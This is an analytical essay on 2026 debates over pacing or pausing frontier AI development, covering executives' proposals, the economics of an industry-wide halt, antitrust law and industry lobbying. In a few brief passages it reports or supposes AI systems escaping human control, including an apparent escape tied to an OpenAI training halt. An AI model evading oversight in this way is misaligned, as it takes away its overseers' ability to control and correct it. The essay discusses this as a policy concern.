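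| Democratic coordination | Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with help from their governments |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them | Governments, including China's |

Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but their presence does not slow the company. The step that Anthropic took alone therefore slowed its progress the least. Amodei wants government support for the second step partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing among themselves to produce less.

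Amodei wanted enough time for companies to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that it was. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman agreed that it did not mean stopping.

Competition from China limits how much time the United States can gain this way. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If Chinese developers were eight months behind and did not slow down, an American pause would use up the lead in eight months. If American companies worked at half of China's speed, the lead would last 16 months, but they would still have given up only eight months of progress. To gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, American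 companies would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down too.

Anthropic wants to lengthen the American lead over China. Amodei supports export controls on chips and, as Willison notes, has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. These measures would slow Chinese developers without their agreement. So Amodei, unlike Hassabis when he spoke of a pause, does not make an American slowdown conditional on a treaty with China.

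### The endorsements of 12 September

Three other executives endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records what each wrote.

Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, was the first to agree, saying "Dario is right". Gibson reports that Musk also repeated his view that AI as capable as humans is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He did not say what SpaceXAI would do differently. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk did sign the 2023 letter.

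Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He gave that statement more weight in an interview Fortune released the same day, saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Public shareholders might well have objected to a long halt. But staying private did not commit OpenAI to slower development, and it could still raise billions of dollars from private investors.

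Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, was more guarded, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that its details needed working through. He did not say which details, or repeat his condition about other countries.

The four executives in Berkowitz's account did not include Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Meta employees had signed the July statement, but their signatures did not commit the company. Berkowitz found no similar change of mind in China. Chinese developers had less reason to want a slowdown, since a company that is behind has a chance to catch up if only the leaders slow down.

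David Sacks, who had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit, replied that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, people would know their motives were commercial or electoral.

The companies then had to agree on what to slow down. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman described three proposals to OpenAI's staff in the autumn, all of which the industry had discussed. The article predicted that developers would find it hard to agree on any of them.

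### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed proposals within hours of each other on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven research, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

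The speed limit is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a developer could not use it to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic would start with an experimental, voluntary wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could lengthen over time.

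Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay that loss of control by 84 days.

Häggström was being generous, because he also assumed that progress stops completely during each wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 50% faster, 14 days without it are worth a little over nine days with it, so the wait costs less than five days. In general, if a new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of W days costs:

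delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 60 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

The limit therefore has little effect while AI is only a moderately useful research assistant, but a large effect once AI does most of the research. That fits Amodei's aim of preventing AI from building its own successors without human understanding. The limit also suits a company that sells AI, because the wait applies only to research on new capabilities, and Anthropic could presumably sell the model in the meantime.

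Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz later reported, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), that pretraining would not start before January.

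Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. Anthropic took this risk without a promise from OpenAI, so it has partly met Sacks's challenge. But it has not adopted the 60 to 90 days on its own, and Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do.

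Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, instead proposed a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which the industry would raise as it became more confident about safety. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to show, at each new level of capability, that their safeguards were good enough.

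They did not explain who would enforce the ceiling, and 凤凰网 notes that, unlike Amodei, they did not mention a role for government. They wanted common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind careless ones, but a careless company could ignore a standard that nobody enforces.

OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures, and that perplexity does not capture some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under the ceiling and still make its models much more capable by improving how they reason.

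### Has any developer supported a permanent ban?

No frontier developer appears to have supported a permanent ban as a company. The employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill did so as individuals. OpenAI's ceiling is incompatible with the bill, because a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence makes sense only if someone will build AI that exceeds it.

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

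Amodei's position is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic Institute's in June, when Favaro and Clark wanted the option of a temporary pause. The two might be compatible if a pause would be good with the whole world taking part, but the world will not take part. That would explain why he called a pause "infeasible" but not why he called it "undesirable". Anthropic may have become less open to a pause as it became more specific about pacing, or Amodei may have meant a pause by democracies alone.

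The closest Anthropic has come to proposing a ban is Amodei's call for a law to stop companies from letting AI build its own successors without human involvement. If an agency kept extending the waiting period until it considered the practice safe, this would conditionally prohibit one way of reaching superintelligence, though companies could still try to reach it through slower research.

| Developer | What it or its leader has supported | Must rivals take part? | Must China take part? |
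|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pacing; in June, the option of a coordinated pause | Not for its own 14-day wait and delay; yes for longer waits | Yes for the June pause; no for pacing, within the limits of the US lead |
| OpenAI | Pacing; an adjustable ceiling on capabilities | It halted alone, but wants common standards | No condition stated for the ceiling |
| Google DeepMind | Pacing in general; Hassabis would support a joint pause | Yes for a pause | Yes for a pause, since other countries must join |
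| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed pacing, and signed the 2023 pause letter | Yes under the 2023 letter | Not stated |
| Meta | Employees signed the July statement; the company joined the White House Accord | Not stated | Not stated |
| Leading Chinese developers | No comparable call by mid-September | – | – |

Some developers support a pause that binds everyone, but mostly on conditions that no one has yet met. Pacing has much more support, but developers have left most of the details open.

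### What developers have done since September

Anthropic has started work with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised. The White House then took up a similar idea in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

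Both deadlines are still ahead, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will meet them. The deadlines also concern oversight, and a company could meet both without delaying training of its next model. That may be why Nvidia could sign even though Huang opposes a slowdown.

Developers kept releasing new models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was introduced in November, two months after Amodei's essay. Releases are weak evidence of whether a company has slowed down, since it may have trained the model before deciding to do so. The speed of improvement is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite of the slowdown that developers had asked for.

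On OpenAI's internal measure, perplexity fell by less than 0.10 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the end of 2025. It then fell by more than that in less than a year, to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The figures come from tests on OpenAI's own code, which outsiders cannot check, and part of the fall came before September.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) covers the period after Amodei's call. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Anthropic would have to halve its rate of progress to return to the earlier pace. Losing six weeks of progress in a year would cut that rate by about 12%.

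In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is still racing. He criticises the company's strategy of staying at the front so that rivals copy its safety practices, because this also pushes rivals to go faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts this tension. He argues that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but says that a company in second place would keep some of it. If so, Anthropic could slow down more than it has without giving up its strategy.

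Gil Luria's test was whether developers had announced a moratorium on training. OpenAI briefly met it in August, weeks before Luria proposed it, and met it again in September if that pause was separate. Anthropic partly meets it, because it is delaying one large training run while continuing other research. No developer has announced a halt of several months, and no two are known to have agreed to stop together.

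The test is stricter than what most developers promised, since they had said that pacing would not mean stopping. But a promise to slow down is hard to check when nobody knows how fast a company would otherwise have gone. Anthropic might have delayed its next model anyway to protect its weights, and OpenAI might have stopped in August after any serious escape. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a training run has started, and Anthropic has given them a date to check.

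## Would an industry-wide halt be in a developer's commercial interest?

A developer that stops improving its models loses customers to rivals that continue. If its rivals stop as well, it keeps its customers and saves the cost of training the next model. So even a company that cared only about profit could refuse to stop alone and still want a halt that binds everyone.

### Two companies

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or halt. The table gives their yearly profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

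| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by racing. The same is true of B, so both race and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both halted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals kept spending more (quoted in 樊, 2026, *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*).

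Promising to halt doesn't change these numbers, so each company still earns more by breaking its promise. The companies could threaten to resume racing if they caught each other cheating. A company that cheated would gain 1 a year until the other found out, then lose 1 a year for the rest of the planned halt. If discovery takes three months, cheating is profitable during the last six months of the halt. Both companies know this, so neither expects the halt to last into those six months, and the same reasoning then applies to the six months before them. A halt without a known end date is easier to maintain by threats alone.

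Inspection and penalties work better. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and the penalty is F, racing reduces a company's expected profit by qF. Once qF is more than 1, each company does better by halting, whatever the other does. The penalty must be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and above 10 if they catch one in ten. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying promises about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Embedded evaluators would raise q, but only a contract or a law can impose the penalty. Both companies in the table would support such a law, because it would raise their profits from 2 to 3.

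The penalty would have to be much larger if a company expected to reach superintelligence by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 4, qF would have to exceed 17. Dissolution and prison, the penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill, might be enough, but a fine that a developer could pay from a few weeks' revenue would not be.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This position fits the table, but a company that cared only about safety might also take it, so the statement does not show Anthropic's motive.

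### Companies that would lose from a shared halt

A company that is behind may expect to overtake the leader. For example, its payoff might be 3 if everyone raced and only 2 if a halt kept it in second place, so it would oppose a law imposing the halt, even though the leader wanted one.

A company that depends on new investment could do even worse. Suppose it loses 3 units a year, which investors cover because they expect a much better model. A halt might cut its training costs by 2 units, but it would still lose 1 unit a year, and investors would have less reason to cover that loss. Safe Superintelligence, which plans no product before superintelligence, is an extreme case. OpenAI is a milder case because it has many paying customers, though it was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round in December.

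Anthropic is closer to the companies in the table. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company had two profitable quarters in a row before its third-quarter loss. It has since raised enough cash to survive a pause of several years.

### How much would a developer save?

According to its third-quarter accounts, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion. The $5 billion it spent on computing power rented at short notice would be the easiest cost to cut in a halt.

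| Share of the short-notice computing power saved | Quarterly operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| Half | $1.9 billion | 11% |
| All | $4.4 billion | 26% |

A halt would probably not save Anthropic the full cost of that computing power, because some of it presumably served customers. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for its long-term contracts, though it could serve customers with the chips it had used for training instead of renting more.

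Even a saving of $5 billion a quarter would be small beside Anthropic's valuation. Over two years it would be worth about $34 billion today, at the 12% return used earlier. Under the two lower revenue estimates, shareholders would lose $100 billion to $200 billion from a two-year pause, and the saving would cover between a sixth and a third of that. The saving would be a clear gain only if today's models could eventually bring in around $500 billion a year. For most shareholders, a shared halt would have to bring other benefits before it was worth more to them than continuing to race.

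### A longer life for each model

An industry-wide halt could benefit a developer by keeping its model on sale for longer before a better one replaced it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a cost structure that worries some antitrust scholars, in which training a frontier model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap. A developer therefore makes most of its money between recovering the training cost and losing customers to a better model. That period can be short. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that one laboratory's model leapfrogged another's on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

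Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs. If a rival overtakes it after nine months, the developer has made a profit of $3 billion, or about $330 million a month. During a halt, the same model would keep earning $1 billion a month with no new training to pay for, so monthly profit would triple.

Whether a halt protects a developer's lead depends on the law's threshold for computing power. Suppose the leader trained its best model with 100 units and a follower used 60. A law that stops all training above 10 units would leave the follower stuck at 60, while one that forbids only training above 100 would let it catch up. The Sanders–Casar pause is like the stricter rule, because its threshold is far below the frontier, while a rule that slows only the strongest models is more like the looser one. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated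 pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but under the looser rule the leader would gradually lose its advantage over rivals who could afford to catch up.

### Fewer new competitors

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a burden that falls on its whole industry. If the burden hurts its competitors more, they raise prices or produce less, and the market price rises. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own costs. Unlike a company that sells at a loss to drive out a competitor, it can profit without losing money first, even if its competitors stay in business.

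If every frontier developer had to spend $200 million a year on testing, that would be 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $400 million. If prices then rose by 1% because start-ups could no longer compete as hard, Anthropic would gain $680 million a year, more than three times its testing costs.

A strict halt would go further, because no start-up could train a frontier model at any price. Start-ups could still sell smaller models or build products on other companies' models. The halt would protect established developers from newcomers with better models, but only those the law could reach.

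### What would use up the gain

An American halt would protect the leading developer only until Chinese developers caught up. American companies would then have to sell older models against better ones. The Chinese models would often be cheaper too, because many are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. A halt might slow the Chinese companies a little, because they would have no new American models to distil from.

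Prices could also fall without foreign competition. Developers now compete partly by releasing better models. If they all had to sell roughly equal models for two years, they would probably compete harder on price. Large business customers can switch between models fairly easily, so they would have a strong reason to bargain. It would be a crime for the developers to agree not to cut prices. In the example above, a price cut that reduced profit from $1 billion a month to $300 million would leave the developer slightly worse off than in the race.

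Staff might also leave during a halt. Many researchers joined frontier developers to build better models, and they receive part of their pay in shares, which could lose value in a halt. Some could move to foreign developers or start companies in fields that the halt did not cover. Anthropic might lose fewer than most. Amodei says that many of its recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, so some might stay for the safety research they would have time to do.

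These losses make it uncertain whether a shared halt would give each company a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The leading company would be most likely to gain if the halt were short, also covered China, and let the company keep selling its current models.

### Could developers legally agree to halt?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

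Safety might not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price argued before the Supreme Court that competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times customers' losses.

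A developer may legally halt alone, because no agreement is involved. A joint halt would need commitments, inspections and penalties to make cheating unprofitable, but these also prove that an agreement exists, so they increase the legal risk. Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga have proposed a scheme in which a failed safety test would pause work on similar models at several companies. In one version, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers that version easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

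Carmakers faced a similar accusation in 1969, when the Justice Department alleged in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* that General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association had agreed not to compete over pollution controls. The companies shared their pollution-control patents and, according to the department, agreed on when to install the devices. In 1961 they allegedly agreed to keep one device off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it a year earlier. In 1964 they allegedly planned to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. They installed the controls on the 1966 models after the state moved to require devices made by other companies.

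The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. The case still shows that the government can treat an agreement about the pace of technical progress as an antitrust offence, even without price fixing. AI developers could answer that they would be delaying the danger, whereas the carmakers had delayed a safety improvement. The case also suggests that a halt carries a commercial risk, because competition from companies outside the alleged agreement helped end the delay.

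On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself, but say that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's confirmation, a few days later, that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

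The replies are weak evidence of an agreement, because nobody specified a speed or a date and the developers kept releasing stronger models. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from talking to each other.

Felstead writes that a law ordering all developers to halt would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Companies can also legally lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. So a developer that wanted a shared halt would have both a legal and a commercial reason to ask Congress for it instead of arranging it privately.

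### The requests for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety standards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline suggests the administration thought the companies wanted protection from competitors.

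Congress was already considering a narrower measure. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their defences. It would cover theft by foreign adversaries, AI-enabled weapons and loss of control over advanced systems (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Google supports the bill. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

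The Banks–Schiff bill would still forbid price-fixing, dividing up markets and other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to security. Developers might argue that a short joint halt after an AI system escaped was a response to loss of control. A two-year halt would be much harder to justify that way.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, Jensen Huang said on a *New York Times* podcast on 23 September that companies asking for regulation should not ask to be excused from existing rules, including those on product liability and antitrust.

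Huang's argument against an exemption from liability is strong, because a developer that thinks its product is dangerous has a poor case for not paying for the damage. His argument is weaker on antitrust, because a safety rule that requires competitors to act together can conflict with a law that forbids it, and someone has to decide which applies. But if Congress ordered the halt, developers would need no exemption, and Huang's objection would no longer apply.

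For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about joint slowdowns. Most rejected an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduced competition.

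A letter from the Justice Department would give developers only partial protection. State attorneys general and customers, such as the four subscribers, could still sue. Only Congress could rule out those lawsuits, by passing the exemption that most of the experts opposed.

### Are the warnings meant to shut out competitors?

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks it would be. After Amodei's essay, he wrote that large developers use such warnings to hold back smaller competitors, 樊 reports. Huang had said something similar in July. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) quotes him as saying that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no one could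 sell generic versions.

The timing of Amodei's call for everyone to slow down gives critics some support. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares at the time. A halt that keeps every company in its present position would benefit the leader most.

Fortune (2026) answers a related charge from David Sacks by noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation. That comparison is not very reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and the White House's Baasch counted only "at least five" frontier laboratories.

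The details of Anthropic's proposals are a better reply to Burry's theory. The company supported a California law, SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Its preferred form of pacing would restrain the strongest models and let other companies catch up, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Anthropic has also delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI halted training alone. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would not give competitors several weeks to gain ground.

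President Trump's objection is also hard to reconcile with Burry's. Trump said that the regulation the developers wanted would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if the government enforced it strongly. A rule might ruin the leading developers or protect them, but it could not easily do both.

The charge is more convincing about open-weight models. Amodei wants the government to be able to block frontier models that fail safety tests. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so regulators would have good reason to test it more strictly. Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit if fewer cheap alternatives reached the market as a result. In July, two dozen companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM, signed a letter against "premature restrictions on open models", according to CTech. The signatories have their own interests too. Nvidia,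 for example, bought Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $13 billion in September.

Smaller developers may lose influence even if the rules are fair. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, Ingham (2026) reports that Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to Anthropic's call for the laboratories to set joint safety standards. If the largest companies write the standards, they will choose tests they already know how to pass.

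Outsiders can hardly check Burry's accusation about motives, but they can check what a proposal would do. Licences, expensive tests and a freeze far below the frontier would tend to protect the leading developers, whether or not their proponents were sincere. A limit on only the strongest models would mostly cost the leaders money.

### Why a permanent ban is different

Most of the gains from a shared halt come early, before foreign developers catch up and prices fall. Suppose these early gains are worth 3 to the leading company in the earlier example. A two-year pause would cost that company 2.5 in lost growth, for a net gain of 0.5. A permanent ban would cost it 15 and bring few additional gains, for a net loss of about 12.

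Developers would still save on training under a permanent ban, but since all of them would, competition would force them to pass most of the savings on to customers. A lead would also be worth less than under a pause, because when a pause ends, the leader can use its better models and larger income to build the next generation first.

These figures assume a broad ban on all stronger models. A narrow ban on superintelligence would cost the leader less, but it would also save less, because developers would keep racing until they reached the threshold.

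A company might still gain from a permanent ban if superintelligence threatened its existing business more than it promised new profits. Suppose a company's business is worth 10 if no one builds superintelligence. Without a ban, there is a 30% chance that a rival's superintelligence makes the business worthless, and a 10% chance that the company builds superintelligence first and gains 20. The expected loss is 3 and the expected gain is 2, so the company is worth 9. A permanent ban would raise its value by 1. A two-year pause would only postpone both possibilities, which at a 12% discount rate would raise its value by about 0.2, a fifth as much.

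The result depends on how likely the company thinks it is to get there first. If it put its chance at 20%, it would be worth 11 without a ban and would oppose one.

Among the large developers, Meta may come closest to having a commercial interest in a ban, because it earns most of its money from advertising and does not rely on selling access to its models. Alphabet and Microsoft also have large businesses to protect, but a ban would reduce the value of Alphabet's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Meta has given no sign of wanting a ban. In 2025 it set up a laboratory to build superintelligence, so it presumably thinks it has a good chance of succeeding.

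## What has the AI industry's political money been spent on?

Political spending is a rough check on what AI companies say about limits, because few companies pay to fight something that does not worry them. In the United States, companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. Super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, must name their donors.

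So far the industry has spent its political money mainly on export controls, government contracts, data centres and state AI laws. Hardly any of it is obviously connected to a ban on superintelligence or a pause.

### Federal lobbying

The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars. A dash means that the analyses behind the table give no separate figure.

| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
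|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | – | – |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | – | 2.7 | – |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | – | 1.3 | – |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | – |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |

Most of the 2025 totals come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Amazon's comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Anthropic's from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Meta spent the most in every period, and Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that it did so again in the third quarter of 2026.

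The specialist AI developers spend less, but their budgets have grown faster. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that it passed Nvidia's in the second quarter of 2026.

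*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts combined third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter. That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own figures, before rounding, total only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. According to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a company's own figure is meant to include those fees already, so adding them counts some money twice. If the companies' own figures also rose by 22%, the three spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter. Double counting may also be why Issue One's 2025 total for Alphabet is $3.5 million higher than the one in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

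Companies list the subjects they lobbied on, but they don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each. In early 2026 Anthropic listed military procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policy, which were the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. It also listed export controls and energy. In the second quarter it added AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta listed children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure. Nvidia and AMD lobbied on export controls.

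OpenAI's entries are much vaguer. One entry in the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists only artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright. That could refer to any of the at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

Economy-wide counts of "AI lobbying" are loose for a similar reason. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter rules, counted anyone who reported an AI issue even once. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That was under 5% of the $2.8 billion in fees they reported from all clients.

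### Why companies spend so little on lobbying

Anthropic's third-quarter results imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, so it spent the equivalent of about 22 minutes of revenue on lobbying that quarter. On the lower revenue estimates used earlier, a two-year pause would cost Anthropic's shareholders at least $100 billion, nearly 30,000 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

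This is partly because the filings don't cover lobbying of state governments, gifts to super PACs or most advertising, and because trade associations file their own reports. The Data Center Coalition, for example, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

Lobbying also consists mostly of people's time, and a company can use only a limited number of lobbyists. Meta already had 89 in 2025, one for every six members of Congress. A chief executive who can meet the president may achieve more than another dozen lobbyists, at almost no reported cost.

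The companies also had a friendly government for most of this period. The Trump administration supported data centre construction and relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Those who want to limit AI have had few allies in power, and laws that are unlikely to pass attract little spending.

Lobbying spending has risen when the government threatened something specific. Nvidia tripled its spending to $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), while it was fighting limits on sales to China. It had cut this to $1.25 million by the second quarter of 2026, after the administration relaxed the limits. Anthropic set its spending records in 2026 while the Pentagon was trying to exclude it from government work. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline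 while the company negotiated. These episodes suggest that a pause with a real chance of becoming law would lead companies to spend much more on lobbying than they do now, whether or not the pause had an end date.

### The super PACs and their donors

Two networks of super PACs have dominated the industry's election spending, and they disagree about regulation.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Brockman and Altman later proposed a ceiling on superintelligence that gave government no role, so the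 proposal does not contradict Brockman's donations.

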